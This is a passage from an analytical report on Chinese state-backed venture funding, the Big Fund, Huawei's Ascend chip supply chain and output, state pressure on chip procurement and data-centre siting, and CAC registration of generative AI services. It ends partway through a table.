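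Some foreign money has returned through partnerships with local governments. Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reported that in November 2026 CM Venture Capital, a Shanghai firm whose investors include GE and Samsung, agreed to start yuan funds with development zones in Hohhot and Liuyang. The firm's founder, Zhou Min, described state capital as a major force among investors in Chinese venture funds.

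### How large the state's share is

The state-owned share of new contributions by limited partners, the investors who supply a fund's money, is usually put at 82% for 2024. 杨's figure of more than 80% for the first half of that year covers commitments across private equity and venture capital, and includes investors that the state only partly owns.

In 2025, state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private equity market, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. This figure is not directly comparable with the 82% for the previous year, which measures limited partners' new contributions, while Zerone's measures commitments in its own sample. "State-affiliated" may also be a broader category than "state-owned". The only like-for-like comparison is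 within Zerone's data, where the share was just under 79% in 2021. A rise of more than eleven points in four years is large, though some of it probably reflects the disappearance of private money rather than an increase in public money.

In the first half of 2026, managers with state backing made up just over a third of equity fund managers but ran 71% of the capital, according to the AI-generated summary published with *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026). This figure measures who manages the money, not who supplied it. Neither this figure nor the earlier ones separate central money from local money. A county investment company and a national fund both count as the state, so a 90% state share is compatible with very little central control.

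### What 1,863 public funds bought

Beraja and colleagues traced which AI companies receive public money. This is hard because most of the money, 73% in their data, passes through intermediate funds. They combined two commercial investment databases with the registration records of 80 million Chinese companies, and followed each government fund's shareholdings through up to four layers until they reached a company that makes something. This let them link over 90% of the money to specific companies. Their data cover 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital, 6,514 intermediate funds, and 45,419 companies.

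Researchers identified AI companies by searching for words such as "machine learning" and "robotics" in the business description each company files when it registers. The search found 1.4 million companies. Government funds had invested in 9,623 of them, fewer than 1%, although *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, gives the impression that the money went to all 1.4 million. The companies that received investment got $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, an average of about $19 million each. Government funds put 23% of their money into AI and private funds put in 21%, so government funds favored AI only slightly more.

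Government and private funds differed more in location. For each province, the economists divided its share of China's government funds by its share of China's AI companies, and did the same for private funds. Private funds were over-represented in rich provinces and almost absent from many poor ones. Government funds were spread roughly in line with the companies, with some excess in poor provinces. The economists think public funds are substituting for private investors in places where private investors rarely invest. This is probably right, but SCCEI points out that many local funds have to invest locally, so some of the spread results from those rules rather than from judgements about where good companies are.

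To compare company quality, the economists counted each company's major AI software products before its first investment. For companies that never received investment, they counted products up to the third year after founding, when a first investment typically arrives. Companies chosen by private funds had produced three times more software than those chosen by government funds. After the investment, however, companies with government investors increased their software output more than those with private investors, by about 500% by the end of 2023.

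The companies with private investors still produced more in total. The same increase in output gives a higher growth rate to a company that started with less. For example, a company with one product when a city fund invests would have six after growing by 500%, while a company with four products when a private fund invests would have twelve after growing by 200%. The comparison with companies that received no investment is more informative. The companies with government money produced substantially more than these, even after the economists accounted for their earlier output.

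Among the 9,623 AI companies, 4,115 had received both government and private investment. In about 71% of these companies the government had invested first.

### Good selection, a signal, or favours

Companies with weak records did well after government funds invested in them, as one would expect if officials were good at spotting promising companies. Companies also did better when the investor was from their own region, although local and distant investors had chosen companies with similar records. The economists infer that local funds know things about a company that cannot be learned from its software count. The same pattern held for private funds, so political favours alone are less likely to explain it.

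However, the study compares companies after the fact, and a fund can raise a company's output as well as predict it, since a start-up with $19 million more to spend can hire more programmers. Timing may also explain part of the result. If public funds tend to invest in companies when they are younger, those companies will have less software at that point and more of their early growth ahead of them. The economists note that the investment records lean towards prominent and successful deals, so the databases may also miss failures. Officials have difficulty finding the best young companies. Min (2025), in *关注政府引导基金作为高教科技筹资的新来源*, a Peking University report, estimates that guidance funds put about 120 billion yuan a year into companies founded by university scientists. Min says that identifying good projects at the laboratory stage is expensive for the funds because the scientists know much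 more about the projects than the funds do.

The figure of 71% is weak evidence on its own that private investors take their cue from the government, because a fund instructed to invest early will often invest first whether or not private investors follow its lead. The economists' better test compares two ways of receiving public money. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund bought shares in a company directly than when the same kind of money arrived through another fund. The difference was larger for companies with little software to show. If private investors cared only about how much money a company had, the route should not have mattered. They seem to have reacted to officials choosing that particular company.

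Cong, Li and Gu (2019), in *国有创投资本对民营资本的引导效应研究*, reached a similar conclusion with a design better suited to establishing cause and effect. Using 44,236 venture investments across all industries from 1998 to 2018, they compared changes in provinces that adopted guidance fund policies with changes in provinces that had not yet done so. State capital increased total investment and drew private money into technology companies. It also led private investors to invest in earlier rounds, although in more mature companies. Cong, Li and Gu interpret this as certification, meaning that private investors treat the state's choice as a sign of a company's quality. Provinces that adopt these policies may introduce other help for technology companies at the same time, which would exaggerate the funds' effect.

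It is harder to establish how private investors interpret the signal. They may think officials have found a good company, or expect officials to favour a company the state partly owns, for example with contracts, permits or land. Beraja and colleagues consider local favouritism unlikely to be the main reason, because private investors responded about equally to local and outside funds when companies had weak records. This is evidence only against favours from the company's own city government. Investment from a provincial or national fund may also make it easier for police forces or hospitals elsewhere to buy from the company, and the economists accept that connections and corruption may play some part.

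In their study of police data, three of the four economists separated software for government customers from software for private ones. The published comparison does not make this split, which would help here because a company that grew on favours should have grown mainly by selling to the state. The signal explanation is therefore the best supported of the three, but the results fit a signal of quality and a signal of protection about equally well. Beraja and colleagues also do not settle whether the new software was worth what the funds spent.

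### The terms founders sign

Public money usually comes with conditions that affect where a start-up operates and what happens to its founder if the company fails. Under the local reinvestment requirement (*fantou*), a local government that puts money into a fund requires the fund to invest a certain amount in the local economy. If a city supplies 20 million yuan of a 100-million-yuan sub-fund and sets the requirement at one and a half times its contribution, the manager must invest 30 million yuan in companies in that city. If three cities join on the same terms, 90 million of the 100 million yuan is committed to those cities before the manager chooses any companies.

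A start-up may satisfy the requirement by opening a subsidiary or a small factory in a city it would not otherwise have chosen. Local officials get a result they can show before their next posting. The project takes up the start-up's management time, and Wang finds that companies often give up longer-term work for tangible short-term projects to meet such demands. The requirement also leads several cities to build up companies in the same industry, because officials in each city want their own.

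Redemption clauses matter more to a founder personally. They require a company to buy back an investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a listing date, a valuation or a revenue target. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain one, and that the founder is personally liable in roughly two-thirds of those cases. On these figures, over half of all deals put the founder's own property at risk.

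For example, a fund that paid 20 million yuan for its stake can demand that sum back with 8% simple interest, or 28 million yuan in total, if the company has not listed after five years. Companies that miss their listing can seldom pay. The fund can then pursue the founder's home and savings, and founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

With few start-ups managing to list, funds now enforce their buyback clauses more aggressively because they have to repay their own investors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court has added to the pressure by saying that investors must use a buyback right within six months of the missed target. An investor willing to give a struggling company another year now risks losing the claim by waiting, and knows that the other investors face the same deadline.

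Under the clause, investors share in the gains if the company succeeds but, as with a loan, get their money back if it fails, at least on paper. This makes pursuing a risky idea much more expensive for founders, since limited liability normally protects them from having to repay investors themselves. It also makes companies harder to close and founders less likely to try again. It is not known how many people have decided against founding a company for this reason.

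Wang concludes that guidance funds are set up for the long term at the national level, with nominal horizons of 15 to 20 years, but that the managers who make the investment decisions want results in three to five. Wang bases this on anonymous interviews with investors and employees, and on the incentives of officials and fund managers, but does not measure how long the funds actually hold their stakes.

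### The State Council's rules of 2025

Government investment funds already had several problems by January 2025, when the State Council's General Office issued the first national guidelines for them. 杨 quotes He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, who complained that the funds invested in the same fields, attracted too little outside money and even harmed the national market. In many places officials used the funds mainly to lure companies from neighbouring cities.

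The guidelines address each of these complaints. Governments may not set up funds to attract investment, and the General Office encourages them to reduce or abolish reinvestment ratios. A government should not run two funds in the same field. Counties need approval from a higher government for a new fund, and local governments may not force state-owned enterprises or financial institutions to contribute. Officials are not to interfere in individual investment decisions, and evaluators are not to judge a manager on the profit or loss of a single project or year. That last rule matters because managers who fear punishment for a loss have a strong reason to insist on guarantees.

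Redemption clauses are not on the list. Under the guidelines, funds should specify in advance how they will sell their stakes, and the contract sets the terms.

A year later the central government added trial rules, which the NDRC interprets (*关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, 2026). Each province must list the industries its funds may prioritise and file the list with the NDRC. Anyone setting up a fund must ask the development and reform office at the same level of government for an opinion on the fields the fund will invest in. The rules also forbid investments that disguise a loan as a share purchase in order to hide local government debt. This ban does not cover redemption clauses, because it concerns what a local government owes and the clauses concern what a start-up owes.

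Some practices have changed. The national venture capital fund has no compulsory reinvestment ratio, although cities that contribute to its sub-funds could still ask for one. The Ministry of Finance intends to judge the fund by policy results and compliance. Qingpu, a district of Shanghai, rewrote its fund's rules in November 2025 to separate oversight, expert review and daily management (*上海青浦发展创业投资引导基金管理办法*, 2025). In April 2026 Shanghai's regulator of state-owned companies issued guidance that also calls for those companies' private equity funds to separate professional management from ownership of the capital.

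The rules have not stopped local governments from creating funds. In mid-2026 Wuhan's technology zone announced four funds of funds worth a total of 18 billion yuan, and it aims for at least 100 billion yuan of new funds by 2030. Xianyang, a city in Shaanxi province, joined a 1-billion-yuan fund that is meant to focus on chips, military technology and developing local industry, according to Yao. None of this breaks the guidelines, most of which only encourage local governments to act or ask them to do so "in principle". But a fund for building up a city's own chip industry serves much the same purpose as one for attracting investment.

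In June 2026 the State Council issued Document No. 54, which raised the requirements for running a private fund. No new private equity or venture capital manager registered that month, which Yue notes had not happened since the registration system opened 12 years earlier. A new team now has to satisfy local financial and securities regulators before it can set up a company. The regulators want to know who its investors are, which is hard to answer when investors first want to know whether the team will get a licence. Teams from state-owned enterprises avoid this problem because they arrive with investors already in place. In the first half of 2026, according to the summary published with Yue's article, 18 managers left the register for each one that joined. If this continues, few of the new managers competing to run the national fund's 600 sub-funds will be independent.

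## Huawei, domestic chips and the national computing network

Guidance funds spread their AI money over thousands of start-ups, but in chips the central government has concentrated very large sums on a few manufacturers since 2014. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, now links several of these manufacturers in one supply chain. It designs AI processors called Ascend, writes the software they need, fills data centres with them and develops its own AI models. Huawei comes closer to vertical integration than any other Chinese AI company, but it relies on other companies to manufacture its chips, and the most important of these is partly state-owned.

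### What the Big Fund bought

The Big Fund, formally the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, got most of its money from the Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank. Wang puts its three phases at 138.7 billion yuan (launched in 2014), 204 billion (2019) and 344 billion (2024). The total of 686.7 billion yuan is more than eleven times the size of the National AI fund.

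The first phase invested in SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips designed by other companies), and in the memory maker YMTC. It also backed suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials such as NAURA and Piotech. Officials designed the second phase for the steps where Chinese companies were weakest. But *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), a study for the Berlin think tank MERICS, finds that both phases spent heavily on front-end manufacturing, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. The third phase, which followed the release of ChatGPT, is meant to expand production of AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

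The Big Fund's results were mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent chip company, collapsed despite the support. SMIC and YMTC now dominate their parts of the Chinese industry, and in 2025 SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make chips at the 7-nanometre level, several generations behind the most advanced factories abroad. SMIC was already China's largest foundry before the fund existed, so the government picked an established leader, as it did with the national AI team. The difference is the scale of the funding. The Big Fund is the most centrally controlled case so far in terms of who started it, who paid and who chose the companies.

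Despite the spending, China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon, because US export controls keep them out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects Chinese equivalents only after 2030. Until then SMIC will probably be unable to print circuits denser than a 5-nanometre process allows. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC will fit about 224 million for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC can still improve by passing each wafer through its older machines more often, but this is slow and ruins more chips.

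### Who owns each stage

After the foundry makes the processor, an AI chip still needs high-bandwidth memory and packaging. High-bandwidth memory is stacked and placed next to the processor so that data can reach it quickly, and a packaging company joins the parts together. The table below shows which stages Huawei owns and where it depends on other companies.

| Stage | Main companies | State ownership | Huawei's position |
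|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | NAURA, Piotech, foreign suppliers | Big Fund investment in NAURA and Piotech | Customer's influence, stakes in some suppliers |
| Fabrication | SMIC | Big Fund investment | Coordination, with first claim on capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC, foreign stocks | Varies by company | Coordination |
| Packaging | Tongfu, Xingsen | Varies by company | Coordination and technical support |
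| Processor design | Huawei | None | Owner |
| Chip software | Huawei | None | Owner |
| Data centres | Huawei, state telecoms operators, private companies | Large | Owner of its own sites |
| AI models | Huawei and many others | Small | Owner of its own models |

Huawei describes itself as a private company owned by its employees. Its investment arm, Hubble, buys stakes across the chip supply chain, often together with the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a fund owned by the city where Huawei has its headquarters. In these joint investments, the state takes part through a local government, and Huawei helps to decide where the money goes. Chang and colleagues consider Huawei the main coordinator of Chinese chipmaking.

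Huawei has no controlling stake in SMIC, yet it has access to up to 70% of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Huawei's position as the unofficial leader of the chip industry's "national team". That could mean that officials told SMIC to put Huawei first, or only that Huawei places the largest orders, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Either way, other designers of AI chips, including Cambricon, Moore Threads and Baidu's Kunlun, compete for the remaining capacity. Designing a chip is relatively cheap and starting a design company is easy, but a new company cannot sell chips without the factory capacity to make them. Huawei's priority at SMIC therefore probably limits competition more than any licensing rule does.

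Huawei built this chain partly because of US restrictions, as well as Chinese planning. It designed its first AI chip for phones in 2017 and one for servers in 2018, and TSMC manufactured both. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts sales to named foreign companies, and a further rule barred it from using TSMC. Huawei redesigned its processor in 2022 so that SMIC could manufacture it.

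Huawei still went on using TSMC's chips. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for a Chinese company acting for Huawei. That was enough for 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, which contain two dies each. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* concluded that TSMC had made the dies in the vast majority of 910B and 910C chips, and Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that also found Korean memory. In April 2026 DIGITIMES reported on a cluster of 10,000 910C chips in Shenzhen designed as a "fully self-controlled" computing base. Huawei and its Chinese partners control how these chips are connected, programmed and operated, but much of the silicon is probably foreign.

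Huawei has full control of its own AI software, but fewer developers use it than use the American alternatives. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. In 2025 Chang and colleagues reported random crashes and such poor compatibility between chip generations that a model written for the 910B needed significant changes to run on a later chip. Huawei also offers MindSpore, a framework of ready-made tools for building AI models. It made MindSpore open source in 2020, a year after the science ministry assigned Huawei "basic software and hardware" on the national AI team. A search on Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, returned 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, both American frameworks. Huawei now helps adapt those two to its chips, which suggests that owning a framework has not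 been enough to attract developers.

### Output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The estimate depends mainly on how much memory Huawei can get:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, available in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Remaining Korean stock and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
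| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the output therefore needs foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls took effect in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei compensates by splitting the work of running a model between two chips. The 950PR processes the user's input, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. The scarcer 950DT is better at the next step, producing the answer word by word.

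To compare different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors, a 2022 model, that would have the same calculating power on paper:

*total computing power = number of chips × average power per chip*

Huawei's 1.5 million chips average about 0.59 H100 equivalents each, or 880,000 in total. Nvidia's 5.9 million average about 3.9 each, or 23 million in total. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average six to seven times as powerful, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. This measure leaves out memory and software. Including software would probably widen the gap, and counting memory speed alone would not narrow it much. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's computing output until 2028.

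Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and the company planned to ship a system of 8,192 in late 2026. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot offer this for thousands of chips, so data crossing its largest system pass through shared connections that can become congested. The system's performance then depends on whether programmers can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

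Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI, estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on each building, because the amount of heat it can remove limits how much power the computers inside can use. They also compared the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips start operating four months after they are sold.

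Three buildings were running at Huawei's Horinger data centre, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 910B chips. Their combined computing power equals that of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye expected a fourth building to open by December 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when a building with the newer 950DT chips should open.

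Huawei's Horinger campus had used only about 11% of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: a Huawei campus in Wuhu and a campus in Ulanqab belonging to the private company VNET. China's limited supply of AI chips is therefore spread over many sites, but training the largest models requires tens of thousands of chips working together.

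### How the state finds buyers for Chinese chips

Published policy, such as the 15th Five-Year Plan's call for more domestic purchases, supports Chinese chips only in general terms. In June 2026 MIIT issued guidelines on AI and communications that set out 17 tasks, along with goals for 2028 and 2030, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, 2026). One goal is a framework by 2028 in which the two industries reinforce each other's development, but this does not specify which processors data centres should buy.

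The measures requiring Chinese chips are known from journalists and their unnamed sources. In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. This window guidance applies wherever there is public money, so a city that puts a few million yuan into a data centre also brings it under the order.

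The government seems to decide on private companies' chip purchases case by case. In September 2026 MIIT asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 chips they planned to buy, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases, according to a report in The Information that Reuters could not confirm (*China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips*, 2026). The chip is meant for professional desktop computers, and some executives expected it to escape US restrictions. An Nvidia spokesperson blamed both US export controls and "China's own limits on US imports". Nvidia has an interest in seeing both lifted, but its statement supports the view that Chinese buyers need permission.

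Within a month, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 chips, with a list price of more than $35 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The number of chips ordered is twice Huawei's estimated output of Ascend chips for the year. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, writes that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 chips. Customers who expect to receive so few have reason to order more than they need, so the orders exaggerate demand. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that China's largest technology companies now prefer Chinese chips.

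The research firm TrendForce nevertheless forecasts that foreign companies' share of China's market for AI servers will fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). The share of Chinese chip suppliers would rise from 46% to 56%, and that of chips Chinese internet companies design for themselves from 20% to 23%. It is difficult to say how much of this is due to Chinese pressure, because the US government restricts the same sales. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips, a weaker model made for China, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia sold none in China in the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That fall came before the reported Chinese order on state-funded data centres.

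Cities also subsidise demand for computing power. Many give start-ups vouchers that cover 20% to 50% of the cost of buying or renting it, and Shenzhen, the most generous, has set aside up to 500 million yuan a year. As Chang and colleagues describe them, the vouchers help fill data centres regardless of who made the chips inside.

In 2026 the NDRC was drafting a much larger programme, which would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). The network would connect China's scattered computing sites by 2028, and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of it. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

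This sum is almost three times what all three phases of the Big Fund put into the whole chip industry, and it would go to chip buyers instead of factories. A central body would start the plan, centrally owned companies would carry it out, and a quota would largely determine which suppliers benefit. But Bloomberg's sources described a draft, so the amount, quota and date could change, and the NDRC might never publish it. Huawei's output also limits the plan, because requiring companies to buy Chinese chips does not itself provide the memory needed to make them.

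### Public buyers that still want Nvidia

In November 2026, a year after the reported order on state-funded data centres, Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. It found projects and equipment agreements worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia chips. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026), a summary of the review, lists ventures backed by local governments, regional cloud data centres, state-owned engineering groups and universities among the buyers. Many buyers sought the H100 or the newer H200, and the projects ranged from rich coastal cities to remote western provinces. In the same week, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reported that the state research centre in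 Shandong was still obtaining Nvidia products despite US sanctions.

The 23 billion yuan combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations. Some of the chips may never arrive, and some installations may predate the order or have received an exemption. Even so, public bodies were still naming American chips in published documents, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected to be punished.

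Contrary to what ownership would suggest, ByteDance and Alibaba, which are private, reported their plans to a ministry, while some state-owned buyers ignored the central government's preference. A plausible explanation is that MIIT can monitor a few very large private customers but not hundreds of local projects, each with its own contractor and deadline. A university that needs a working computer this year also gains little from adopting Huawei's software early.

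### "Eastern Data, Western Computing"

The location of computing work is a second test of whether companies follow state direction. China's internet users and companies are concentrated in the east, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In 2022 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to move heavy computing work to western provinces. It named eight national hubs containing ten clusters of data centres, and public investment had reached $6.1 billion by August 2024, according to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by Introl, which installs computing equipment. The programme was meant to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion calculations a second, in 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

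Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and Wang finds that many were outside the west. Building in the east did not always go against the programme, because three of its eight hubs are there, around Beijing, Shanghai and the Greater Bay Area. Builders also had strong reasons to stay, since eastern mayors get no credit for data centres in Gansu and services that must respond immediately work better close to their users. Models can be trained anywhere, so training was the kind of work the programme was best suited to move.

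Many of the new sites built during the boom stood idle or ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, and companies have since scrapped more than 100 projects. Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies complained that they lacked chips. Unused capacity could coexist with a shortage because training a large model requires thousands of similar, well-connected processors at one site, which counties with a few hundred chips each cannot offer. Local governments and investors, who had built without first finding customers, bore most of the cost of the unused capacity.

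The central government responded through the NDRC, which told local governments to avoid duplicating one another's investments and tightened the approval requirements for new data centre projects. These limits probably achieved little. Projects may have been cancelled more for lack of customers than because of the NDRC, and construction has continued. Wang reports that many people in the industry doubt the state will push hard to reduce overcapacity, because cheap computing helps spread AI. The central government has this power on paper but typically uses it late, and these limits seem to have come after most of the money was committed.

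Since then builders have gone west in large numbers, at least to Inner Mongolia. The region has signed AI computing projects worth around $27 billion, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. In August 2026 the energy technology company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab that it plans to expand to 2 gigawatts, about seven times the capacity of Huawei's four AI buildings at Horinger. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) credits the country's institutional advantages, but also says companies were seeking cheaper land and electricity and a cooler climate. These were available in 2023 too, so the type of demand probably changed. As AI data centres grew from megawatts to gigawatts, the price of electricity became more important than the distance to customers.

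Occupancy in the west also seems better. Epoch AI uses a reported figure of about 76% of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around Huawei's campus. A rack in use can still contain idle chips, so this figure is not the same measure as the 20% to 30%, but it suggests some of the planned clusters found tenants.

The national network is partly an attempt to make the scattered sites more useful by connecting them. In December 2025 China switched on a research network, the Future Network Test Facility, which connects 40 cities with about 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre. Its operators say it achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl. Separate jobs, such as answering questions from different users, are easy to divide between cities. Training one large model is much harder because the processors must exchange results constantly,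 and Huawei already struggles with this among 8,192 chips on one site.

### Independence or weaker chips

The argument for building the whole chain in China starts from the risk of losing foreign supply. Nvidia's H20 sales in China fell from a million a year to zero after one decision in Washington, and a decision like that could not stop Chinese data centres from running on Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes the Chinese leadership as planning for the long term and convinced that it must secure its own computing power. On this view, a secure supply justifies using slower chips, even if Nvidia's best product outperforms them.

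Integration could also improve the chips. Epoch AI describes a process in which Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips run more of their work on Ascend and find faults in the hardware and in CANN. Huawei fixes the faults and learns early what new models require, which helps it design the next chip. Better chips attract more users, who find more faults. Nvidia built much of its lead by working with American AI companies in the same way. Chinese developers often publish their models and may be more willing to share the details with a supplier. But Epoch AI judges that the process has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

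Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that the performance of a single chip is the wrong measure, because Huawei competes with whole systems of connected chips. The argument has some merit, since much of the work of running a model depends on how fast memory can deliver data. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, would deliver as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, but less than a third as much computing power per dollar. Larger systems also use more electricity, which China has in abundance and subsidises.

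Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in 2025 that customers were running popular models on Chinese chips and starting to train some on them. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output of that chip, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The delivery company Meituan reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats this as a test of how close China is to training leading models on its own hardware. A year earlier, Chang and colleagues had called Huawei's chips especially unsuitable for large training runs.

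However, the gap in chip performance is growing. The best Nvidia chip does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects this ratio to reach 17.5 by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has brought forward its plans for new chips, but Nvidia keeps improving with factories that Huawei cannot use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips, if the US allowed their sale in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The report defends US export controls, but the same estimate indicates how much computing power Chinese AI companies could lose under a strict Chinese ban on these chips.

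Huawei also has less reason to improve when buyers are obliged to choose it. Once a company has rewritten its software for CANN, it has to rewrite it again to leave, and it may have to do so even if it stays, because of the incompatibility between Ascend generations. The larger Huawei's share of SMIC's capacity, the fewer alternatives buyers will have.

How much harm these restrictions do depends mainly on the United States. If Washington blocks the good chips anyway, a Chinese order not to buy them does little harm and mainly helps Huawei by guaranteeing sales while it catches up. If Washington relents, the same order keeps Chinese companies from using chips they clearly prefer. MIIT's handling of the RTX PRO 5500 suggests that the central government understands this, since it seems to have been ready to let the largest companies buy a chip they might actually receive. The government thus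 both loosens and tightens its control over chip purchases, and it can adjust demand for Huawei's chips from month to month.

The technology giants have avoided depending on a single chip supplier. Alibaba developed a way to train one model on a mixture of foreign and Chinese chips. Alibaba and Baidu are also expanding production of their own processors, which compete with Huawei's for the same Chinese memory, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of the leading memory maker's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years and will accept higher costs when they cannot get them.

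## Registration, entry and closure among developers of AI models

SMIC's limited factory capacity restricts who can sell AI chips in China. Companies that develop AI models need no factory, and an entrepreneur can start such a company in the same way as any other business. Before opening a generative AI service to the public, the company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

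The registration duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China released that April was much stricter. It would have made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer could have guaranteed. Carnegie researchers describe how Chinese scholars published proposals for softening the draft while companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly. The final version adopted many of their suggestions.

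### Whom the rules cover

The measures apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", terms the regulations do not define. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the measures cover every AI service open to the Chinese public, including those developed abroad. Apple, for example, completed the procedure for its AI features on tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a news item linked from Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

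Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company can therefore train a model for a bank's internal use, or sell only to customers abroad, without registering under these rules. Companies that supply AI to other businesses often file under an older set of rules anyway, and they account for 20% of the entries in the CAC's algorithm register, which dates from 2022.

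English-language writers often use "registration" for three different procedures:

| Procedure | Who needs it | Who reviews it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Services that recommend, rank or generate content for the public | CAC, online | 5,822 (November 2025) |
| National filing | Companies offering the public a generative AI model of their own | Provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | 1,245 (October 2026) |
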